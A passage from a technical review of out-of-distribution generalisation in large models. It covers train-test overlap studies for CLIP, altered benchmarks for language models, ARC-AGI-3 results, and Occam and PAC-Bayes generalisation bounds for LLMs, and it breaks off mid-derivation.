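A tight line relating source and target error across a thousand models doesn't establish that lowering source error causes target error to fall. Researchers can't adjust source error directly. They make a network larger or train it for longer, and both errors change. The line could arise because low source error limits target error, as in the weight-ratio bound. It could also arise because larger networks learn better features, which lower both errors, in which case source error only indicates how good the features are.

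In the comparisons by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, Llama and Mamba follow similar curves relating source loss to target loss, which is evidence against transformers having a special ability to generalise to new distributions. Whatever carries over to the target is therefore something that both architectures learn from the same data by the time they reach the same loss. The comparisons don't distinguish between good coverage of the target and a set of features that would work even without coverage.

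The lines also describe only the models that people have trained. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a good classifier's answers with random guesses takes it off the line. Both accuracies then move towards chance in proportion, which traces a curve on the probit scale. Such a classifier has no practical use, but it shows that source accuracy doesn't logically determine target accuracy. Teney and colleagues found less artificial exceptions by saving models at different stages of training.

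None of this matters much to a developer who wants to know whether a larger model trained on the same data will do better on a familiar kind of target. The fitted curves are good evidence for that, but weaker evidence about why a model succeeds. Brandfonbrener and colleagues were surprised that losses on code were predictable for models trained on data without code, and they suggest several possible reasons. The models may all learn features with similar statistical properties, or skills that work in any kind of text, such as picking up patterns from the context. Or the source data may already include part of the target, because code files contain English and collections of English contain some code.

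## Are the tests really outside the pretraining data?

The overlap between English and code raises doubt about whether many of the tests that large pretrained models pass are out of distribution. The argument from scale relies on such overlap, but enough of it would mean that the training data already cover the tests, which would leave little out-of-distribution generalisation to explain.

"Already cover" can mean several things. Suppose we test a model on a pencil sketch of a dog.

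- **Exact duplicate:** the training data contain the same sketch, perhaps cropped or resized.
- **Near neighbour:** they contain another pencil sketch of a similar dog.
- **New combination of familiar parts:** they contain sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, but no sketches of dogs.
- **Novel rule:** the test asks for something no training example taught, such as sorting the sketches by a rule invented for the test.

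A model could classify the duplicate from memory, and it could often classify the near neighbour by copying the label of the most similar training image. Neither method works for a new combination or a novel rule.

The best evidence comes from CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. Researchers have retrained it with some of those images removed. Removing images very similar to the test images affected its test performance fairly little, but removing images in the same general style affected it a great deal.

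### CLIP's robustness and the first checks for overlap

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, so that an image and its text get similar lists. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples from the test's own training set.

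The tests were seven datasets of "natural" shifts from ImageNet, including sketches, artworks, video frames and objects seen from unusual angles. ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, made five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet's validation images. Zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted datasets by up to 75%. It had high effective robustness, meaning its accuracy on the shifted datasets was higher than its ImageNet accuracy would predict.

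Radford and colleagues looked for test images that also appeared in the training data. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain they detected was 0.6 points, on a dataset of birds. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photo was taken, 21.5% of the images overlapped, but this raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. The text that came with those duplicates often didn't mention the location, so having seen the image helped little.

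This analysis makes exact duplicates an unlikely explanation, but Radford and colleagues couldn't check how many duplicates their detector missed among 400 million images. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the analysis either, as the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out, because the training data aren't public.

One failure suggested that CLIP depended on having seen broadly similar images in training. It scored 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, worse than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels, although it read digitally rendered text well. A search of the training data found almost no images that resembled MNIST digits. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittle generalisation of deep learning. It relies instead on the assumption that training on a sufficiently varied dataset will make all data effectively in distribution,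 which they called "naive".

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP beat comparable ImageNet models on natural shifts but generally not on the other shifts in the benchmark. We would expect this if CLIP's advantage came from having seen the kinds of pictures people post online.

### Which ingredient made CLIP robust?

CLIP differed from earlier image models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the loss function.

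Earlier work had already ruled out dataset size, because training on a random subset of the data moves a model along the accuracy line but not off it.

To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained one model on the images and their text, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with class labels. The CLIP-style model was roughly as robust as ordinary ImageNet models of similar ImageNet accuracy. Its best version scored 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of the same classes. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise found that CLIP models trained on these captioned ImageNet pictures were not robust, whereas those trained on larger web collections were.

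Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, keeping a varied set of Flickr images but removing the language model. They first trained a network on the images alone. They then gave an image a class label whenever its caption contained the name of the class, and trained the network further on those labels. The resulting network matched the performance of one trained with CLIP on the same collection.

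"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" (Fang et al., 2022) concludes that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. Captions help only indirectly, by letting developers use varied images that nobody has labelled by hand.

Two explanations remain. Varied data may teach features that also work on kinds of image missing from the data, or the data may already contain the kinds used in the tests.

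### Removing the near neighbours

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and measured the similarity of two images by comparing the lists of numbers that an existing CLIP model assigns to them.

LAION contained much closer matches to the test sketches than ImageNet did. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A model trained on LAION had an accuracy of 35% on the sketches least like anything in its training data and up to 69% on those with near-identical copies there.

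This correlation doesn't show that the matches caused the success, since a typical drawing of a common object may be both easy to recognise and common online. So Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the matches and retrained the model. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. This left over 190 million images, none of them closer to a test sketch than that sketch's closest ImageNet image.

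Deleting the near neighbours lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. CLIP's advantage over such a model therefore fell from about 36 points to 31, so the near neighbours accounted for only about 5 points of it.

The deletion removed only some sketches. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, similar sketches of dogs were removed, but sketches of other animals and objects remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and asked whether CLIP could combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise sketches of dogs. A later experiment removed the whole style.

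### Removing a whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) divided images into natural images and renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The division was based mainly on texture, so an image counted as natural if it preserved fine surface detail and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. A third label covered ambiguous images, such as a photograph with a large drawing added to it.

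They labelled 19,000 images from LAION by hand and trained classifiers to label the rest. To keep the resulting sets pure, they set the confidence threshold so that 98% of the accepted validation images were correctly labelled. This discarded most of the 200 million images, leaving 57 million natural ones and 16 million renditions. They also ran the classifiers on the data left after the earlier deletion and found that it still contained about 11 million renditions.

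They then trained one CLIP model on the 57 million natural images and another on 57 million random LAION images, and tested both on several datasets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind. The table shows the results alongside those from the earlier deletions.

| What they removed | Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 million near neighbours of the test sketches | ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2% | 44.8% |
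| 5.7 million near neighbours of the test artworks | ImageNet-R | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Renditions and ambiguous images (both training sets had 57 million images) | Seven sets of renditions | 39.6% | 17.8% |
| The same | Five sets of natural images | 37.0% | 39.7% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained no renditions. The relative drop was similar for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would recover the lost accuracy.

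When Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%, reversing the loss. This is barely above the 39.6% reached with the random sample, which contained perhaps 5 to 8 million renditions. The first few million renditions therefore seem to matter far more than the next few million, although the random sample also contained many ambiguous images that may have helped. In terms of the weight ratio, renditions have a share of at least 8% in the random sample and almost none in the natural set.

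The abstract calls CLIP's generalisation from web-scale data an "illusion". That is too strong for the results. A score of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, so something does carry over from photographs to drawings. Models that had seen more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. (The 17.8% may be slightly too high as a measure of transfer, because a classifier with 98% precision could let a million unsuitable images into a set of 57 million.)

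On three natural test sets, which include unusual viewpoints and deliberately difficult pictures, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. So drawings in the training data don't explain this part of CLIP's advantage. But web photographs may cover more viewpoints and backgrounds than ImageNet does, and nobody filtered the training data to remove the extra ones.

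Together, the experiments suggest that CLIP needs training images in the same style as the test images, but doesn't need close matches to each one. They don't establish that it can recognise a familiar object in a familiar style without training on that combination, because neither experiment removed every sketch of one class while keeping sketches of the others.

### Whether pretraining covered a test or the model learned it

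Even if the pretraining data contains images similar to the test images, a model may not have learned from them. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) compared the presence of similar images with whether the model had learned from them. They used CLIP models that were fine-tuned on several kinds of image and then tested on a new kind.

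They scored each test image on its similarity to the closest image in LAION and on its alignment, the similarity that the pretrained model assigned to the image and its correct label before any fine-tuning. Alignment predicted accuracy very well, while similarity to LAION predicted it only weakly. Accuracy was close to zero for some poorly aligned images and nearly perfect for well-aligned ones.

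Teterwak and colleagues split five standard test collections at an alignment score of 0.21 into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" parts. Every fine-tuning method they evaluated did poorly on the out-of-pretraining part, including recent ones that had seemed to be major advances. Some methods did better on the in-pretraining part than a model trained on the target images.

The scores don't fully justify the names. The alignment score measures how well the model already handles an image, whatever the reason. A blurred photograph of a common animal may be poorly aligned even if the pretraining data contain thousands of similar photographs. Teterwak and colleagues say they make no assumption about how alignment arises, and they chose the threshold because accuracy starts to rise there. They also had to discard images scoring below 0.15 because so many had wrong labels. The result shows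 that fine-tuning rarely makes up for what pretraining failed to learn, but it doesn't show which images were missing from the pretraining data.

Fine-tuning can also remove robustness. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's features on ImageNet's training images, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) tracked how robustness changed from one pass through the data to the next in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They used ordinary image classifiers, some of them pretrained on JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned these on ImageNet.

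Effective robustness peaked partway through training and then faded, usually to zero by the end. Networks that started from random weights never had any. The peak was higher when the pretraining dataset was larger or more diverse, or contained harder examples. At their peak, the pretrained models correctly classified 10% of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong.

As effective robustness faded during fine-tuning, the models usually kept getting more accurate on the new images, but they lost their advantage over other models with the same ImageNet accuracy. A natural explanation is that the pretraining data included similar images. A half-tuned model would still use what it learned from 300 million varied images, while a fully tuned one would depend more on patterns specific to ImageNet. But the advantage could also fade if pretraining had instead taught generally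 useful features, because fine-tuning could overwrite those too.

One way to limit the problem of coverage is to avoid models trained on web-scale data. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023) compared 100 pretrained models and left LAION-trained ones out of the main study because LAION might contain the test data. Better pretrained models still helped substantially. On OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in four styles, the best reported algorithm for this kind of shift reached 64.7% accuracy with a standard network. A larger network pretrained on 14 million ImageNet images reached 87.4% with ordinary training. On DomainNet, a larger collection, the figures were 59.5% and 77.8%.

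Large gains therefore don't require hundreds of millions of images. However, the comparison changed both the network's size and the data. ImageNet also contains renditions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues' classifiers identified at least 0.4% of its standard training set, or about 5,000 images, as such.

### Fresh and altered tests for language models

Researchers can rarely retrain a large language model with part of its data removed, so most of them have changed the test instead.

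The simplest change to a test is to write new questions of the same kind. GSM8k is a public set of school arithmetic problems that later models may have trained on. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned about 1,200 new problems of matching style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that assigned the old problems a high probability, which suggests partial memorisation. The strongest models showed little or no drop.

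Memorised answers therefore can't explain most of the strong models' success on these problems. But the new problems were designed to closely resemble the old ones, so the test doesn't show how far the skill extends.

Other tests keep the subject and change a detail. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned school maths problems into templates in which names and numbers could vary. They also added statements that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Adding one such statement lowered accuracy by up to 65% in some models, though the arithmetic was the same.

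In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on 11 tasks with changed rules, including addition in bases other than ten. In base ten, 35 + 47 is 82, but in base nine the same digits add up to 83. A model that has learned how carrying works only has to carry at nine instead of ten, whereas one that has mostly learned base-ten sums will go wrong. The models did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions.

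Both explanations predict some loss of accuracy on base-nine sums. These sums do appear on the internet, but far less often than base-ten ones, so the rule is rare more than new. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) separates frequency from difficulty more cleanly. GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher, in which each letter stands for another a fixed distance away in the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The decoding procedure is the same for both, so a model that simply followed it would do equally well on each.

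### Synthetic data with known boundaries

If researchers generate all the training data themselves, they know exactly what the model hasn't seen. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to test whether chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, lets it solve new kinds of problem.

One study trained small language models from scratch to apply two operations to short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so CATS becomes PNGF. The other moves the last letter to the front, so CATS becomes SCAT. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write out the steps.

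The models were almost always right on combinations that had appeared in training. They almost always failed on a combination left out of training, even when both operations had appeared in other training combinations. They often produced fluent steps that led to a wrong answer. Strings of unfamiliar length and changes to the question format also reduced accuracy. A little further training on the missing cases quickly fixed the failures, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as an extension of the training distribution rather than evidence of general reasoning.

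This is clear evidence that writing out steps does not by itself produce generalisation to new combinations. It is weak evidence about large pretrained models, because the experiment removes the breadth of training tasks that is supposed to help them. When a model sees two operations in only a handful of combinations, training puts little pressure on it to learn them as separate, reusable parts. The experiment does not test whether a model learns to combine operations when it sees a great many of them in a great many combinations, as it does when trained on much of the internet.

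### How quickly a failure can go out of date

The tests on altered problems mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't establish the limits of current systems. ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly such scores can change. It is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

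When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% on its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every developer. The March score therefore did not prove that large models fail as soon as a task leaves their training data.

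This result refutes the prediction that such models can't cope with unfamiliar games, but it doesn't explain why they now can. The foundation's scores come from games it doesn't publish, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. But once a benchmark is public, a developer can create thousands of similar games and train on them. The test games would then closely resemble the practice games, or combine familiar parts in new ways. A developer might also have improved the model's ability to explore and form hypotheses in any setting. Either change would raise the score, so outsiders can't distinguish them by the score alone. The score also depends on the harness. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

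When developers keep their training data secret, some of the four degrees of novelty are harder to check than others. Anyone can rule out exact duplicates by writing new questions after a model's release. Ruling out near neighbours requires searching the training data. To show that a rule is novel, we would also have to know that no training example taught it in another form. This is hard even with an open dataset. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had access to all of LAION but still had to label thousands of images by hand to find out how many drawings it contained, and "drawing" is a much clearer category than "problem that requires the same reasoning".

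### What counts as out of distribution for a web-scale model?

Zhai (2025) argues in *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis on representation learning, that for foundation models "it suffices to study subpopulation shift", rather than truly new inputs. In a subpopulation shift, every input that can occur in the target distribution can also occur in the source distribution, and only the proportions change. For example, a cat shelter's photographs are a subpopulation of all the photographs online.

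His reasons are that the pretraining set is so large that it very likely contains the test samples, and that developers usually fine-tune a model before using it on a new distribution.

The first reason can't be true of individual inputs, because almost any prompt of a few hundred words is a sequence nobody has written before. It must mean that the pretraining data contains each *kind* of input, and whether that is true depends on how finely we divide the kinds. LAION certainly contains sketches, but it may not contain sketches of a particular tool in a particular style. Even ordinary inputs can be rare in the data, since CLIP's 400 million training images included almost nothing like MNIST's handwritten digits. The second reason applies better to a company that adapts a model to its own documents than to someone typing an unusual question into a chatbot.

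Zhai's main conclusion is that generalisation under distribution shift is extremely hard, even in the restricted case of a subpopulation shift. He cites a large study in which giving rare groups more weight during training, the obvious remedy, did no better than ordinary training on most real datasets.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. They argue that the shifts these models face "differ in kind" from those in earlier research, partly because training now happens in stages, each with its own data. A coding request in an odd format may be familiar from pretraining but unlike anything in the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. If the model fails, it may have the knowledge but misread the request. Whether the request is "in the training distribution"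 therefore depends on which stage is meant.

Wang and colleagues also argue that several shifts often occur together, as when a doctor asks about a new drug in an unfamiliar group of patients, and that nobody can list them all in advance. They argue that no change to a model's weights would let it handle some inputs, including questions about events after training, questions about private documents, and calculations that need perfect precision. For these, a system has to search, use a calculator or ask somebody. Wang and colleagues accept that scale improves many kinds of out-of-distribution behaviour, but deny that it can supply information the model never received.

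Wang and colleagues make their strongest case about missing facts. They only sketch an argument for the limit on calculation, and it rests partly on failures of models from 2023. But the questions that expose missing facts are hardly unusual inputs. "Who won yesterday's match?" probably appears many times in the training data, but the correct answer has changed. This is a concept shift, which Zhai excludes from the start by assuming that the labelling rule stays fixed. The two positions are therefore compatible on missing facts, because Zhai is discussing familiar questions whose answers stay the same.

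The two sides still disagree about unusual combinations, such as the new drug in the unfamiliar patients. One would call this a very rare member of the source distribution, and the other would say it lies outside. The distinction makes little difference to the argument from scale, because the weight-ratio bound gives no useful guarantee whether the target is extremely rare in the source or absent from it.

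## Can compression or a preference for simple functions explain it?

When low error on the source distribution does not guarantee low error on a different one, success there has to come from inductive bias. The best-known candidate is a preference for simple functions. On this view, networks tend to learn functions with short descriptions, and such functions tend to be right on new data if they fit the training data. The second claim is a theorem when the new data come from the source distribution. Extending it to a different distribution requires a further assumption about which rules are simple.

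### The Occam bound

VC dimension gives one number for a whole hypothesis class. The Occam bound, also called the finite-hypothesis bound, instead gives each function its own limit on the gap between training and test error. The limit is small for simple functions and large for complicated ones. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) includes a short proof of the bound.

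Take a single classifier $h$ that somebody fixed before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that $m$ examples make $h$ look better than it is by $t$ or more:

$$\Pr\big[\epsilon_S(h) \ge \hat\epsilon_S(h) + t\big] \le e^{-2mt^2}$$

Training chooses $h$ after seeing the data, so we need a statement about all the functions at once. Before looking at the data, we give every function a weight $P(h)$, with weights that add up to at most 1. We then let each function use a share $P(h)$ of the total failure probability $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2mt^2} = \delta P(h)$ and solving for $t$ gives the permitted gap for $h$. The chance that any function exceeds its permitted gap is at most the sum of the separate chances, $\sum_h \delta P(h) \le \delta$. (This step is a weighted union bound.) So with probability at least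 $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

$$\epsilon_S(h) \le \hat\epsilon_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

The weights $P(h)$ can come from a description language. Let $L(h)$ be the length in bits of the description of $h$. If no description is the beginning of another, the weights $2^{-L(h)}$ add up to at most 1. With these weights, $\ln(1/P(h))$ becomes $L(h)\ln 2$, so the permitted gap depends on the number of description bits per training example. The shortest possible description of $h$ is the shortest program that produces it, and the length of that program is the Kolmogorov complexity of $h$. No general method can compute that length, but any compressed file of $h$ gives an upper limit on it, which is enough for the bound.

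We have to fix the description language before seeing the training data. Otherwise we could wait for training to finish and give the resulting network the one-bit description "0". The language can include anything that doesn't depend on the data, such as the network's layout and its random starting weights. It doesn't have to be a good guess about the truth, because a poorly chosen $P$ makes the bound loose but leaves it valid, as Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*.

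### How short is short enough?

The small Inception network from the random-label experiments has 1.65 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. For a gap of at most 10 points with $\delta = 0.05$, we need

$$L\ln 2 + 3 \le 2 \times 50{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 1{,}000$$

so the description can have at most about 1,440 bits. That is 180 bytes, or less than a thousandth of a bit per weight.

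A network that has memorised random labels can't be described so briefly, because a function that reproduces the labels from the images has to contain all the information in them. For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, that is about 166,000 bits, and the bound then permits a gap of 107 points. The bound therefore depends on what the network learned, whereas VC dimension is the same in both cases.

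The arithmetic is very different for the larger of the two invented language models, which had 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 32 billion bits. If the tokens were independent, its error rate on new tokens could exceed its training error rate by at most 2.7 percentage points, compared with 133 under the VC bound.

Simplicity explains little of this improvement. Uncompressed, at 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 128 billion bits, and the bound still allows a gap of only 5.4 points. If every weight gets the same number of bits, every setting of the weights has an equally long description, so we are just counting the functions in the class again. The count is much smaller than the VC calculation suggests because a 16-bit weight can't store the long strings of digits that make the VC dimension so large. This model has nearly 2,000 training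 tokens for every weight and could not memorise them all. We therefore don't need a preference for simplicity to explain why its generalisation gap is small, although we do for the image network.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a probability distribution over models. We choose a distribution $P$ before seeing the data and another, $Q$, afterwards. The bound limits the average source error of models drawn from $Q$. The formula is the same apart from small terms, except that the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ replaces $\ln(1/P(h))$. This divergence is the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over models drawn from $Q$.

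This can save a lot of bits. Suppose $P$ spreads its probability evenly over $2^{20}$ settings of a weight, and $2^{12}$ of them work equally well. Naming one setting takes 20 bits. If $Q$ is spread evenly over the settings that work, the divergence is $\ln(2^{20}/2^{12})$, or 8 bits. Flat minima, where the loss barely changes as the weights move, therefore give better bounds than sharp ones. Wilson warns that flatness isn't all that matters, and that people can construct flat solutions that generalise no better than sharp ones.

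### Bounds for language models

Such bounds were hard to obtain for language models because the tokens in a document depend on each other, the loss has no upper limit, and the models are very large. In their 2023 paper, Lotfi and colleagues dealt with all three problems and obtained what they describe as the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models.

They treated each document, rather than each token, as one independent example. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. If guessing among 50,000 tokens makes up 1% of the mixture, the actual next token always has a probability of at least 0.01/50,000, so the loss can't exceed about 22 bits. To shorten the model's description, they kept the network's random starting weights and trained only a few thousand to 200,000 numbers that determine the changes to those weights.

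The resulting version of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model) has 124 million weights and a guaranteed loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. But the compression made the model much worse. It often wrote ungrammatical sentences, and its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2 of the same size. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits per token, which is vacuous.

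A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens instead of documents as examples. Given the text so far, the actual loss on the next token differs from its expected loss by an amount that averages zero. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sums of such differences, even when the tokens depend on each other. Counting tokens gave billions of examples, far more than the number of documents, so the models no longer needed such drastic compression. Rounding the weights of publicly available models after ordinary training was enough.

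| Model | Tokens in the dataset | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Uniform guessing | Bound on share of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 9 billion | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 9 billion | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

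These models write good text, so the bounds now cover models people would use. A simpler predictor had a worse bound. When Lotfi and colleagues limited both GPT-2 and a table of word statistics to the four preceding tokens, the bound was 7.9 bits for GPT-2 and 22.4 bits for the table.

The bounds get looser as the models grow, although larger models usually predict better. At exactly 2 bits per weight, the Occam formula allows a gap of about 6 points for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA2 and 20 for the 70-billion-weight version, because the description is ten times as long and the dataset is the same size. The 2023 paper reported the opposite trend for four larger versions of GPT-2, but the improvement was slight, as the bounds ranged only from 11.95 to 12.10 bits. Its bounds on the share of wrong predictions showed no consistent trend.

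Counting tokens also changes what the bound covers. It now limits the expected loss when we keep the training contexts and redraw only the next token. If the data contain "she poured herself a cup of tea", the bound allows for "coffee" at the end, but it doesn't cover a sentence that begins differently. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that the bounded quantity is still informative because text often has many possible continuations. They report a 97.9% correlation between an estimate of it and accuracy on other tasks. However, they compare only GPT-2 models of different sizes, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate with accuracy across those models.

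### Why the gap might shrink with scale

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) bound the same quantity more tightly in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*. They consider models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Their main variable, $C$, is the model's description length per training token, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With $b$ bits per weight, $C$ is about $b\ln 2/20$.

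The bound exceeds the training loss by the sum of four parts. The sizes below are rounded and assume a vocabulary of $V = 50{,}000$ tokens and 3 bits per weight, which makes $C$ about 1/9.

| Part | Formula | Size in nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Description length times the loss of uniform guessing | $C\ln V$ | 1.2 |
| Variation of the loss from token to token | $\Sigma\sqrt{C}$, with $\Sigma \approx 0.1$ | 0.03 |
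| Cost of mixing in uniform guesses | $\sqrt{2C}$ | 0.47 |
| Loss added by rounding the weights | measured | 0.1 |

The total is about 1.8 nats, on top of a training loss of around 2. Uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11. The main part of this bound is proportional to $C$, rather than to $\sqrt{C}$ as in the earlier bound, so dividing $C$ by 100 divides that part by 100 instead of by 10.

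They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of public models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using 4 bits per weight. They left out the largest model because rounding its weights failed. The bound and the training loss both improved with size, and the variation $\Sigma$ fell from about 0.67 at 100 million weights to 0.38 at a billion, according to their fitted curve. But the largest part of the bound, $C\ln V$, didn't shrink, because $C$ is constant when the bits per weight and the tokens per weight are fixed.

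Finzi and colleagues argue that $C$ itself falls, using a measure of description length that doesn't count weights. In their scheme, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token using the network's probabilities, which takes more bits the less likely the token was. Both then train on that token, so their networks stay identical, and they move on to the next one. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network. The total message length is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final network leaves an estimate of the information in the network.

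By this measure, $C$ is the average amount by which the loss during training exceeded the final loss. A model that learns quickly and then improves slowly has a small $C$, however many weights it has. Using published scaling laws, Finzi and colleagues calculate that $C$ falls as $D^{-0.37}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. Ten times the data would reduce $C$ to 43% of its value, but would reduce the full bound on the gap only to about 65%, because for very large models the term that comes from mixing in guesses dominates. They suspect that better mathematics could remove that term.

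This is a prediction about an upper limit, and it relies on extrapolation. At the sizes of the Pythia models, the message-length method gives looser bounds than rounding the weights, and Finzi and colleagues expect it to give tighter ones only at 20 to 30 billion weights. They also acknowledge that the method uses the training curve to show that the network contains little information, but doesn't explain why the curve has that shape.

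### Do networks prefer simple functions?

A bound of this kind implies that a simple function with low training error will have low source error, but it doesn't explain why training would find a simple function when so many complicated ones fit the data equally well. One possible reason is that most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues argue for this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), and their 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, describes the experiments in detail.

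In one experiment, researchers used functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) such functions. They measured the complexity $K$ of a function by how well a standard compression method shortened its list. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones, and a function's probability fell roughly as $2^{-K}$.

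One experiment tested whether this preference matters by weakening it. In networks with tanh units, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions. Networks with the stronger and weaker preferences were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested on the other 64. For simple target functions, the networks with the weaker preference did much worse. A third learner, which picked at random among all $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance. For very complicated targets, all three did badly.

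Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakened preference made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as an average one. It still failed because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. If each function has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely overall. Suppose the probability falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$ (an invented figure). Functions with $K = 100$ are then collectively about 1,000 times as likely as those with $K = 50$, and training will usually find a complicated function that happens to fit the data.

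The same probabilities lead to the bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, and let $P(S)$ be the total probability of the functions that fit the training sample perfectly. Take $Q$ to be $P$ restricted to those functions, so that $Q(f) = P(f)/P(S)$. The KL divergence is then exactly $\ln(1/P(S))$, and the PAC-Bayes bound becomes roughly

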